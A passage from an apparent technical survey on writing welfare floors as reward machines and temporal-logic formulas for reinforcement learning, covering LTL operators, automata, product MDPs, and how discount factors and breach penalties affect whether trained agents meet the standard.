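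In the experiments, an agent that read only the top symbol of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares. An agent that read the whole stack and a counting agent with ordinary Q-learning each succeeded only in the smallest maze. A second counting agent, which also updated its estimates for counter values it had not experienced, did not succeed in any of the mazes, although it was among the best on a simpler counting task.

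The top symbol is enough in the maze because it shows the next step back, but it is not enough for a running surplus. If the stack holds one token for each point saved, the top token shows only that the person has something left, so the agent can't tell a surplus of 1 from a surplus of 20. The penalties would still be correct, but the agent could not plan to avoid them. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether the top k symbols are enough. It solves the problem with the full stack, up to some maximum height, and checks whether situations with the same top k symbols always have the same value and the same best actions.

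Numeric reward machines make a standard shorter to write, but they can't express more than ordinary reward machines can. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), a machine can refer to a whole-number variable with fixed bounds, and it responds to whether the variable has just fallen, reached its goal or done neither. The variable can't rise, so it suits a fixed allowance of bad months but not a surplus that good months can restore. An agent can't learn from the short version directly, because one machine state covers many stages of the task. Software first has to expand it into an ordinary reward machine. For a task with N separate subtasks that can be done in any order, such as collecting N boxes, the number of states in the expanded machine grows exponentially with N.

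*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) takes a more general approach, in which the designer writes the reward in a language for monitoring software. The language has variables and memory, so it can express every ordinary reward machine and also tasks that require unlimited counting. The agent has to see the stored values here too.

Symbolic reward machines address a different problem, the need for a labelling function. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces labels with conditions on the raw observation, such as "w < 3". The designer can then write the threshold in the machine itself, and welfare can be any real number. In each machine state, the conditions must determine exactly one next state for every possible observation. These machines still have finitely many states, so they cannot track an unlimited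 surplus either. Their conditions also depend only on the new state of the world, so a norm such as "support anyone who is below 3" needs an observation that includes the programme's last action.

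## Writing the standard in temporal logic

A designer who draws a reward machine by hand must choose every state and transition. The designer can instead write the standard as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for conditions on sequences, and let software build the machine. Pnueli introduced LTL in 1977, and engineers first used it to specify how programs should behave. The formulas are short, but a designer can easily write one that permits far more than intended.

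### The operators

Besides the label "low", for a month below 3, let "ok" hold in any month when welfare is 3 or more. A formula combines such labels with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and four temporal operators. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define them over infinite sequences. In month t:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds in month t + 1.
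- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds in month t and every later month.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds in month t or some later month.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds in month t or some later month, and φ holds in every month from t up to that point.

A path satisfies a formula if the formula holds in its first month.

"Until" (U) often causes mistakes because it requires its second condition to hold eventually. A programme that keeps someone's welfare at 10 for ever but never discharges them breaches "ok U discharged". The weak version, W, also accepts a path on which welfare stays ok for ever and discharge never happens. Neither version requires welfare to be ok in the month of discharge.

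Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying such mistakes after a talk on robot planning in which the introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, Greenman and colleagues tested students taking an applied logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and found similar errors in both groups. Most errors came from translating English into LTL, which a designer has to do to encode a standard. A quick precaution is to write down a few short paths, decide which should pass, and check the formula against them before compiling it.

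### What the formulas permit

"Always at or above 3" is written G ok, where ok means that the person is at or above 3. It applies from the first month, so a person who enrols at 2 breaches it before the programme can act. G(ok → X ok), or "once at 3, stay there", avoids this problem, but a person who stays at 2 for ever also satisfies it, because it only constrains people who have reached 3. Adding F ok requires them to reach 3 at some point, without setting a deadline.

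"Whenever below, back above by the following month" is G(low → X ok). For a limit of k months, the designer lists the alternatives:

G(low → (X ok ∨ XX ok ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ ok))

This permits k low months followed by one good month, repeated forever. With k = 11, a person can be below 3 for eleven months of every year. The formula also puts no limit on how far welfare can fall.

Without the deadline, the formula becomes G(low → F ok), which is equivalent to GF ok, "above 3 infinitely often", because F includes the present month and so a month that isn't low already satisfies F ok. Under GF ok, good months can become ever rarer. A person who is ok only in months 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies the formula, although the long-run share of good months is zero.

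"Eventually above 3 for good" is FG ok. It tolerates any finite stretch of misery, so fifty years at 0 followed by a permanent 3 will pass. Putting FG in front of a weaker condition does not always strengthen it. "From some point on, the person always recovers eventually" is FG(F ok), and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) notes that a formula of this shape is equivalent to GF ok.

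An agent with an LTL objective maximises the probability that its path satisfies the formula. It has no reason to prefer supporting someone from today over neglecting them for ten years and supporting them from then on, because both plans satisfy FG ok with probability one.

### Safety, guarantee, recurrence and persistence

Manna and Pnueli sorted temporal properties into a hierarchy of classes. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, describe the main ones in terms of prefixes, meaning the records that exist after one month, two months, three months and so on. Take a simple test of whether the latest month in a record is at 3 or above. Requiring different sets of records to pass this test gives four standards:

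| Class | Records that must pass | Formula | What a finite record can establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | All | G ok | A breach, but never compliance |
| Guarantee | At least one | F ok | Compliance, but never a breach |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many | GF ok | Neither |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | FG ok | Neither |

A property is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H months always determine whether it holds. An example is "at 3 or above in each of the first three months", written ok ∧ X ok ∧ XX ok. Finitary properties are exactly those in both the safety and guarantee classes. They are tedious to write in plain LTL. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms.

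An obligation is a combination of safety and guarantee properties, such as "never below 3, and eventually discharged". Combinations of recurrence and persistence properties form the reactivity class, and every LTL formula is equivalent to one in that class.

Recovery within k months is a safety property, not a guarantee property, because k + 1 low months in a row prove a breach. Without the deadline it is a recurrence property, and no auditor could ever show that the programme had breached it or a standard of "eventually for good". A floor meant to protect a person therefore belongs in the safety or finitary class. The class also affects the kind of automaton the designer needs and, as Yang and colleagues prove, whether the standard is PAC-learnable.

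### Programmes that end

A programme that closes after twelve months produces a finite path, which LTL on finite traces (LTLf) is designed to handle. The syntax is the same, but "always" now means "in every month up to the last". As a result, GF ok and FG ok both reduce to "welfare is 3 or more in the last month", so an agent could neglect someone for most of the year and still comply.

The designer must also decide how to treat "next month" in the last month, when no next month exists. A strong next formula (X) is false there, while a weak next formula (N) is true. The path 4, 4, 4, 2 ends in a low month with the required recovery still pending, so it violates G(low → X ok) but satisfies G(low → N ok).

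*Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) adds that "not next" and "next not" differ on finite paths. For example, "whenever low, ok next month", G(low → X ok), and "never low twice running", G ¬(low ∧ X low), are the same standard on infinite paths. But the finite path 4, 4, 4, 2 violates the first and satisfies the second.

LTLf is the better choice when there is a real end date, as in most training runs. Its formulas compile into deterministic finite automata, which always have a unique smallest version. Automata for infinite paths are much harder to make deterministic and to shrink. But if a programme has no end date, adding an artificial last month can change the standard, as it does with GF ok.

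While a programme is still running, its record may not yet settle whether it meets the standard. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) describes a three-valued logic, LTL₃, that returns true, false or "?" (undecided) for the record so far. G ok is "?" until the first low month and false from then on, while FG ok stays "?" however long the record gets.

Finite-trace methods can also handle open-ended standards. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) introduces logics that can require all, some, infinitely many or all but finitely many of a run's finite prefixes to pass a test. These logics can express everything LTL can. Weinhuber and colleagues give the first translation from LTL into one of them, LTLf+, so a designer can write ordinary LTL and still use finite-trace automata for most of the computation.

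### From formula to automaton

To compile a formula, software can work out what remains to be satisfied after each month. Take G(low → X ok), "whenever below, recover by the following month". After an ok month, the same formula remains. After a low month, the formula remains together with a duty to be ok in the month that follows. If that month is low too, nothing can satisfy what remains. The automaton has one state for each of these situations:

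| State | What remains to be satisfied | After an ok month | After a low month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | The formula | Clear | Due |
| Due | The formula, and ok in the coming month | Clear | Breach |
| Breach | Cannot be satisfied | Breach | Breach |

De Giacomo and colleagues construct the same kind of automaton for a safety property in a different way. They build a finite automaton that recognises records containing a violation, make its final states permanent, and then swap the final and non-final states.

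A finite automaton also needs a rule for accepting infinite paths. Under the Büchi condition, it accepts a path that visits accepting states infinitely often. Here "clear" and "due" are accepting, so the automaton accepts exactly the paths that never reach "breach".

Every LTL formula can be compiled into a finite automaton, though the automaton is sometimes far larger than the formula. So LTL over these two labels, like finite reward machines, cannot express the running-surplus floor for a programme without an end date. If the state already includes the running total, the designer can add a label "debt" for a negative surplus and write G ¬debt.

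### From automaton to product MDP

The automaton joins the support programme in a product MDP just as a reward machine does. Some of the transitions are:

| From | Action | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ⟨4, clear⟩ | Spend elsewhere | ⟨3, clear⟩ with 0.6, ⟨4, clear⟩ with 0.4 |
| ⟨3, clear⟩ | Support | ⟨4, clear⟩ with 0.8, ⟨3, clear⟩ with 0.2 |
| ⟨3, clear⟩ | Spend elsewhere | ⟨2, due⟩ with 0.6, ⟨3, clear⟩ with 0.4 |
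| ⟨2, due⟩ | Support | ⟨3, clear⟩ with 0.8, ⟨2, breach⟩ with 0.2 |
| ⟨2, due⟩ | Spend elsewhere | ⟨1, breach⟩ with 0.6, ⟨2, breach⟩ with 0.4 |
| ⟨2, breach⟩ | Support | ⟨3, breach⟩ with 0.8, ⟨2, breach⟩ with 0.2 |

Three automaton states and eleven welfare levels make 33 pairs, but only 20 can arise for someone who starts at 3 or above. For example, "due" occurs only when welfare is 2, because welfare falls one point at a time.

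Definitions differ on when the automaton reads a label, so anyone who checks an encoding needs to know which convention it follows. In this table, the automaton reads the label of the month just reached. The software must therefore also feed it the first month's label at the start, or a low month at enrolment won't count. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses the label of the state the world is leaving. The automaton then runs one month behind, and someone who has just fallen to 2 is still paired with "clear".

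### End components

Whether an infinite path satisfies the formula depends on where the process ends up. An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available in them, within which the agent can stay for ever and get from any state to any other. Under any policy, the process eventually settles in an end component with probability one. Once inside, the agent can choose to keep visiting every state in it. Under a Büchi condition, an end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

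The recovery product has two maximal end components, meaning ones that no larger end component contains:

- **Accepting:** the eight pairs from ⟨3, clear⟩ to ⟨10, clear⟩, with both actions allowed at 4 and above but only support allowed at 3.
- **Rejecting:** the eleven "breach" pairs, with both actions allowed everywhere.

The pair ⟨2, due⟩ belongs to neither, since both actions there carry some risk of a permanent breach. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula from this pair is 0.8. That probability is 1 from 3 or above, and 0 for someone who enrols at 0 or 1, because one month of support can't bring them to 3.

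The accepting component excludes spending elsewhere when welfare is 3. That action leads to a low month with probability 0.6, and support then fails with probability 0.2, so each use has a 12 per cent chance of causing a breach. As with the running-surplus floor, a programme that has no end date and must comply with certainty can therefore never spend elsewhere at 3, and never uses the month of grace.

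### Why Rabin rewards gave way to Büchi automata

The recovery formula has a deterministic Büchi automaton, in which each label leads to exactly one next state. De Giacomo and colleagues build such automata for the safety, guarantee and recurrence classes, but no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises the persistence formula FG ok. Early work therefore used deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs (B, G), each with a bad set B and a good set G (here G is not the operator "always"). The automaton accepts a path if, for at least one pair, the path visits B only finitely often and G infinitely often. FG ok needs only one pair, with low months in B and ok months in G.

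In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues turned each pair into a reward function that penalises visits to B and rewards visits to G. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, then for some pair and a large enough penalty, every policy that maximises the reward also satisfies it with probability one. Hahn and colleagues found two counterexamples.

One is a grid of four cells in which the agent must settle permanently in either of two good cells and never enter a forbidden one. Moving once from the start takes the agent to one of the good cells by chance, and it always succeeds if it then stays there. But each good cell belongs to a different Rabin pair. An agent rewarded for only one pair has no reason to stay in the other good cell, so it moves on and risks entering the forbidden cell. If the two moves are equally likely, it succeeds only two thirds of the time.

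The other counterexample has one pair and no bad set. Its reward depends on how often the agent makes an accepting transition, while the formula requires only that the agent never stop making them. Suppose a safe policy makes one every ten steps forever, and a risky policy either makes one at every step or never makes any, with equal probability. The risky policy earns an average of 0.5 per step and the safe one 0.1, so the agent chooses the risky policy and has a one-half chance of violating the formula.

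Hahn and colleagues replaced Rabin automata with limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which may offer a choice of next state early on but are deterministic once they have made an accepting transition. For FG ok, such an automaton has a "waiting" part, where any month is allowed, and a "committed" part, where one low month causes permanent rejection. The agent chooses when to jump from the waiting part to the committed part by taking an extra action. If it jumps too early, the automaton can reject a path that satisfies the formula.

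A Büchi condition removes the problem in the four-cell grid because nobody has to pick a Rabin pair in advance. The frequency problem can still arise with Büchi automata, so Hahn and colleagues also changed the reward to track the probability of acceptance. With both changes, their method found policies that satisfy the formula with probability one in both counterexamples.

Some automata with choices are unsuitable because they require the agent to predict the future. For example, if the agent must declare today whether next month will be low, one of the two declarations will turn out to be correct, but the agent can't yet know which. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, call an automaton "good for MDPs" if the agent can always resolve the automaton's choices as it goes without lowering the best achievable probability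 of success. De Giacomo and colleagues build automata with this property for all four classes and prove that combining them with "and" or "or" preserves it.

### Restoring the margin

Plain LTL uses labels that are either true or false. A month at 2 and a month at 0 have the same label, so the formula gives the agent no reason to prefer 2. Quantitative logics replace true and false with numbers.

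*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of LTLf in which every label has a value from 0 to 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" the highest. If the designer sets ok to w/3 when welfare w is below 3 and to 1 otherwise, G ok has the value 0.67 on the path 2, 8, 8, 8 and 0 on the path 0, 8, 8, 8. The value now depends on how low welfare falls in the worst month, but still not on how many months are low, since the path 2, 2, 2, 2 also scores 0.67.

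The paper turns formulas into reward monitors, which are automata with registers that store quantities such as the lowest value so far. Its enlarged state pairs the world's state with the monitor's but leaves out the registers. A designer should add them, because without them the reward is not Markov.

In eleven of twelve simulated tasks, agents with quantitative monitors completed more of the task than agents with true-or-false monitors. The gain was largest in a task where the agent swings up a two-link arm (95 per cent against 5) and under two percentage points in four of the others. Rewards written by hand for each task did better than the quantitative monitors in nine of the twelve. The monitors also lose some of their benefit for floors because, once the agent violates a safety formula, the reward stays fixed at zero or below for the rest of the run, however far welfare falls after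 that.

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to real-valued quantities and real time. Its formulas can contain "w ≥ 3" directly, and its operators can have time limits, such as F≤1 for "within one month". STL also gives each path a robustness score, which is positive if the path satisfies the formula and negative if the path breaches it. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the rules for calculating this score. The condition w ≥ 3 scores w − 3, "and" takes the minimum of its parts' scores, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

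The recovery standard becomes "in every month, welfare is at 3 or above now or within one month". Its score is the lowest value, over all pairs of consecutive months, of the better month minus 3. (A final month with no successor is left out.)

| Path | Robustness of the every-month floor | Robustness of the recovery standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 8, 8, 8 | −1 | 5 |
| 4, 4, 2, 4 | −1 | 1 |
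| 4, 2, 2, 8 | −1 | −1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 8 | −3 | −3 |

The last two paths have identical labels in LTL but different robustness scores. However, the recovery score also ranks 2, 8, 8, 8 above 5, 5, 5, 5, because it rewards welfare well above the threshold. A designer who cares only about shortfalls can cap each month's score at 0.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues give a run still in progress a range of possible final scores. If a twelve-month programme has had months at 5 and 4, the final score for the every-month floor lies between −3 and 1. If the third month is at 2, the range narrows to between −3 and −1, so a breach is certain. The researchers use STL formulas as the events that move a reward machine between states. They recommend formulas that cover short periods, because a long formula's score provides little information until the run is nearly over.

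Using robustness as the reward is risky. For the every-month floor, a steady welfare of 4 has a robustness of 1. The earlier lottery between 1 and 9, with one toss for the whole programme, has a robustness of −2 or 6, which averages 2. An agent that maximises expected robustness therefore chooses the lottery, which has a 50% chance of breaching the floor. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) give this as their reason for maximising the probability of satisfaction instead.

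Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas can be compiled into automata with clocks. In one worked example, a robot must eventually reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves, return within one time unit. A sliding scale near each boundary accounts for the margin, so a position of 3.1 counts as 60 per cent inside and 40 per cent outside. Part of the outside share starts a clock for the return deadline.

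Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks. The agent had to visit two target regions in order, avoid unsafe ones and, in the harder version, return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting a target. They compared it with agents that received robustness as their reward and had either a window of past observations or a recurrent network as memory. These agents did much worse once the return deadline applied, while agents trained with the new method satisfied the formula in all or nearly all test runs. A variant without the sliding scale complied about as often but usually with smaller margins.

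The method's memory can also fill up, because each pending deadline may need its own entry and the researchers allowed 50 entries. Once the memory is full, the method discards any new deadline and treats it as missed, which lowers the agent's reward even if the agent later meets the deadline.

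## Choosing the discount rate and the penalty for a breach

Even when an automaton classifies every history correctly, the trained agent can end up with the wrong policy. The learner maximises a sum or an average of rewards, which may rank policies differently from the probability of meeting the standard. How much the rankings differ depends largely on the discount factor γ and the penalty for a breach, both of which the designer has to choose.

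Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show that discounted returns can favour frequent success over certain success, as average rewards did in the counterexample from Hahn and colleagues. Suppose the standard is GF ok, "at 3 or above infinitely often", and the agent earns 1 for every ok month. Action A makes every second month ok, for ever. Action B makes every month ok with probability α, and otherwise leaves the person below 3 permanently. The discounted returns are

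A: 1/(1 − γ²)  B: α/(1 − γ)

A meets the standard with certainty, but B has the higher return whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ). *DeepLTL* (2024) uses α = 0.99 in its version of the example. With γ = 0.99 as well, A returns 50.3 and B returns 99, so the agent accepts a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure in exchange for more frequent ok months. Lowering γ makes B less attractive, but for any γ above 0 there is still some α below 1 at which B wins. (Voloshin and colleagues put the threshold for α at 1/2, which is its limit as γ approaches 1.)

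### How large the penalty has to be

The obvious way to discourage breaches is to penalise them. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, while a risky action gives 1 per step but causes a breach with probability p each time. The penalty P applies in the step when the breach occurs, and the agent receives no reward after that.

With γ = 0.99, the safe action is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The value V of always taking the risky action satisfies

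V = 1 − pP + γ(1 − p)V, so V = (1 − pP) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The safe action wins only if V is below 50, which means

P > 0.5/p − 49.5

| Chance of a breach per step | P must exceed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | No penalty needed |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 450.5 |
| 0.0001 | 4,950.5 |

The term 0.5/p is the average extra income the agent collects for each breach it causes. The 49.5 is the future income it loses after a breach, which would be only 4.5 with γ = 0.9. If the agent keeps earning after a breach, as it does when a reward machine resets, the 49.5 term disappears and P must exceed 0.5/p. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the penalty must be larger when failure doesn't end the process.

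Since 0.5/p grows without limit as p approaches 0, no finite penalty fixed in advance works for every possible value of p. Suppose the designer believes that p is 0.001 and sets P at 1,000 to be safe. If p is really 0.0001, the risky action is worth 89.1 and the agent takes it at every step, so a breach is certain to happen eventually. With monthly steps, one person would go over 800 years on average before a breach, but a programme with 1,000 people would have one about every ten months.

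A designer who knows more about the process can calculate a sufficient penalty. If every action has a certain outcome, p drops out and the delay before the breach matters instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes unsafe states permanent and charges the agent C at every step it spends there. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0.5 and 1, and a wrong move makes an unsafe state unavoidable within H steps. The wrong move earns at most 1 a step until then, while staying safe earns at least 0.5 a step for ever. Staying safe is therefore better if

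C > 0.5/γᴴ − 1

With γ = 0.9, the penalty C must exceed 5.3 when H is 24 and 277 when H is 60. With γ = 0.99, no penalty is needed in either case. *Safe Value Functions* reports the same exponential growth in the required penalty for short-sighted agents. This matters for welfare because neglect may take years to show up as a breach.

When outcomes are random, the penalty also depends on how much the agent's choices affect the risk. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. They prove that an optimal policy minimises the chance of an unsafe ending if the penalty is larger than

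(highest reward − lowest reward) · D/K

as well as larger than the worst ordinary step reward. D is the longest expected time before the task ends. K, which they call controllability, measures the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending. As K approaches 0 the penalty grows without limit, just as 0.5/p does. They describe the formula as an exact threshold, but in their own four-state example a smaller penalty based on K alone was also enough in some cases.

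Calculating D and K requires information about every policy, so the practical algorithm derives a penalty from the agent's own value estimates and treats K as 1. In a random environment, the penalty rises gradually as the agent enters unsafe states by accident. The agent therefore finds the right penalty partly by committing breaches, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with real people.

### When a larger penalty doesn't help

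So far there has always been a safe option. Suppose instead that the support programme has to choose between two plans for someone whose welfare must never fall below 3:

- **Plan X** breaches the floor in the first month with probability 0.1, and otherwise never does.
- **Plan Y** breaches it with probability 0.0001 in each month, for ever.

The probability of never breaching the floor is 0.9 under X and 0 under Y. If the first breach brings a penalty P and γ is 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 0.1P under X but only 0.0099P under Y. The agent therefore chooses Y, and raising P only increases the difference. To make the agent choose X, the designer would have to raise γ above about 0.9991, and this threshold approaches 1 as Y's monthly risk falls.

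*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that this problem is general. It considers translations that turn the states, actions, labels and standard into a reward machine with a discount factor, without using the transition probabilities. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximises the discounted reward also maximises the probability of meeting the standard. The paper shows that no translation of this kind preserves optimality for reachability standards such as "eventually at 3 or above", and notes that a small change to the proof covers safety standards such as "never below 3".

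The idea of the proof also applies to X and Y. Suppose first that Y has no monthly risk. Y is then the better plan, so a valid reward must give it a higher return than X by some margin. Now suppose Y has a tiny monthly risk. Y is certain to breach the floor eventually, so X is now the better plan. But if the risk is small enough, the breach will probably come so late that discounting almost removes its effect on the return. Y then still has the higher return, and an agent maximising the reward chooses the wrong plan.

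This argument applies to machines of any size. Alur and colleagues point out that it also rules out discounted rewards that depend on the entire history, so adding memory can't solve the problem.

Still, Y isn't obviously the worse plan for a real person. Over 80 years it breaches the floor with probability 9.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for X. A designer who means "during this person's lifetime" should write that into the standard. With a fixed end date the designer can set γ to 1 and give a penalty of 1 for the first breach only, and the expected return is then exactly minus the probability of a breach. (If the reward also includes output, the designer still needs a penalty large enough to outweigh it.)

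### Long-run averages and the petrol station

If there is no end date, a long-run average gives the distant future full weight. Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 1 each month until the first breach and 0 from then on. A run's average is then 1 if it never breaches the floor and 0 if it does, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of never breaching, which is 0.9 for X and 0 for Y. The machine takes only labels as input, so the same one works in every environment, and a similar machine works for reachability.

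However, Alur and colleagues prove that no machine of this kind works for GF ok in every environment. To be correct in simple cases, the machine must give a higher average reward when every month is ok than when every month is low. Someone who is ok in one month out of a thousand also satisfies GF ok, but their average reward is close to that of someone who is never ok. An option with a 90 per cent chance of making every month ok can therefore score higher than one that guarantees rare ok months for ever, although only the second is certain to meet the standard.

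Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it can, by giving an optimality-preserving translation to average rewards for every ω-regular standard. These are the standards that a finite automaton over infinite paths can recognise, and they include everything expressible in LTL.

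The paper first explains why the translation needs memory, using the example of a car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step, the car can stay where it is or make a trip to the station and back. If the reward is Markov, a car that makes one trip and then stays put for ever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never makes the trip, because a single trip has no effect on an infinite average. So whenever the correct policy is optimal, never visiting the station is also optimal, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

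A reward machine with three states solves this. The states track whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one, and the machine gives a reward of 1 at each step only while the count is one.

The general translation starts from the product MDP and its accepting end components, where the agent can stay for ever and meet the standard. Each contains a smaller accepting component with only one permitted action in each state. The machine uses enough of these smaller components to cover every state that belongs to at least one of them. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in a selected component and follows its actions, and 0 for ever once the agent deviates. The reward no longer depends on how often the agent visits accepting states. In the example of actions A and B, A now has an average reward of 1 and B has an average of α, so the agent chooses A.

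To build this machine, the designer must know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the designer doesn't know which are possible, the machine also has to record every transition it has seen and update its instructions as new ones appear, which makes it exponentially large. An ordinary floor needs only the small machine that gives reward until the first breach.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem about GF ok, because that theorem covers machines that read only labels and must work in every environment. The 2024 machine reads the state, the action and the next state, and software builds a different one for each set of states and actions. It can therefore distinguish a low month that is a step on the way back to an ok one, while a label-only machine reads only that the month is low. The theorem about discounted rewards also holds, because the new translation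 uses averages.

Averages give a first breach next month the same weight as one a thousand years from now, and they also make learning harder. The paper's algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each more accurately than the last. With probability one, its policies are optimal from some point on, but the agent has no way to detect when it has reached that point.

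### What the alternatives give up

Other methods keep discounting, rule out risky actions directly, or restrict which standards the designer can use. The table compares how several of them score the two plans.

| Method | Plan X | Plan Y | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of never breaching | 0.90 | 0 | X |
| Long-run average | 0.90 | 0 | X |
| Limit-exact scheme, parameter 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Y |
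| Limit-exact scheme, parameter 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.50 | X |
| Discounted LTL, λ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Y |
| Infinite penalty | −∞ | −∞ | None |
| Removal of unsafe actions | Excluded | Excluded | None |

**Limit-exact schemes** give the right policy once a parameter is close enough to 1. In the method of Hahn and colleagues, every accepting transition has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of ending the process in a winning state, and the agent maximises its chance of getting there. According to Alur and colleagues, the agent in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) earns 1 − γ₁ in accepting states, with a discount factor of γ₁ there and a higher one elsewhere. Voloshin and colleagues use eventual discounting, which discounts only in accepting states. With γ = 0.99, eventual discounting gives A a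 return of 100 and B a return of 99, so the agent correctly chooses A.

These schemes are much less useful for a floor. Every ok month is accepting, so the discount applies every month, as in the ordinary method. After rescaling, a run that breaches after n ok months scores 1 − γⁿ under all three schemes, with ζ or γ₁ replacing γ where appropriate. The parameter must exceed a value that depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

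Voloshin and colleagues give a bound on the error. The policy's probability of meeting the standard is at most 2 · log(1/γ) · O below the best possible, where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that fail. Plan Y has about 10,000 ok months before its breach, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is at least 201, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.01 would require a γ of at least 0.9999995.

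Hahn and colleagues tested their parameter ζ on a choice between two chains of states. One chain had accepting transitions throughout but ended in failure, while the other led to success. At low values of ζ, Q-learning still gave both chains the same estimated value after 20,000 episodes, so the agent chose at random and succeeded half the time. The estimate for the failing chain reached its true value of 0 only when ζ was 0.9999. In theory, any ζ works when some policy is certain to succeed, but the learner still has to distinguish two very similar estimates.

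**Discounted LTL** makes the discount part of the standard. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) scores "always ok" as 1 − λⁿ if the first low month comes after n ok months, and as 1 if no month is low. It scores "eventually ok" as λⁿ if the first ok month comes after n low months, so earlier success scores higher. These standards are PAC-learnable. If every operator has the same discount factor, a reward machine can reproduce the score exactly. If the factors differ, an optimal policy may need infinite memory.

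Discounting means the floor is no longer absolute. With λ = 0.99 per month, a first breach after 50 years lowers the score by only 0.0024. Combining requirements can also have odd results, because "and" takes the lower of two scores. Suppose the standard is "always ok, and eventually discharged", but discharge would push the person below the floor of 3. The optimal policy keeps them ok for about 69 months and then discharges them as soon as possible. Under plain LTL this policy would score 0, because it breaches the floor.

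**Infinite penalties**, which Sauté RL uses in theory, rule out a risky action however small p is. But they can't rank two plans that both carry some risk, and training replaces them with a large finite penalty, which brings back the 0.5/p problem.

**Removing unsafe actions** avoids the need for a penalty. To do this, the designer must know which actions, in which states, allow the agent to avoid a breach for ever. That depends on which outcomes are possible, not on their probabilities. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) points out that an agent learning without a model lacks this information, and uses a penalty instead. The paper's agent also receives a bonus for keeping its choice of actions random, a common training technique. With that bonus, a large enough penalty can bring the agent within any chosen positive tolerance of full safety.

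**Average-reward learning for continuing tasks** lets an agent learn in one unbroken run. The method in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) covers only "absolute liveness" standards. If a path meets such a standard, it still does after any finite stretch is added at the beginning. GF ok and FG ok qualify, but "never below 3" doesn't, because adding a single low month at the start would breach it.

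The main method also assumes that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other, which rules out death and permanent loss of contact. It gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and lets the agent return the automaton to its starting state for a penalty. The penalty again has to exceed a threshold that depends on the unknown process. Kazemi and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings for each method and example, with 10 million training steps and no restarts. In many examples, none of the combinations worked for the methods of Hahn and of Bozkurt, but the new method had working combinations in every example. When the older methods could restart, training times were broadly comparable.

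Kazemi and colleagues also show how to maximise a second reward, such as output, among the policies that meet the standard. Their example has one state that satisfies the standard and another that gives the reward. If the first is an ok month and the second is a month of output, the best policy under GF ok leaves the person below 3 for longer and longer stretches. A policy with a fixed cycle can also come within 1 per cent of the maximum output while giving the person only one ok month in every 200.

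## Keeping the added memory small enough to compute with

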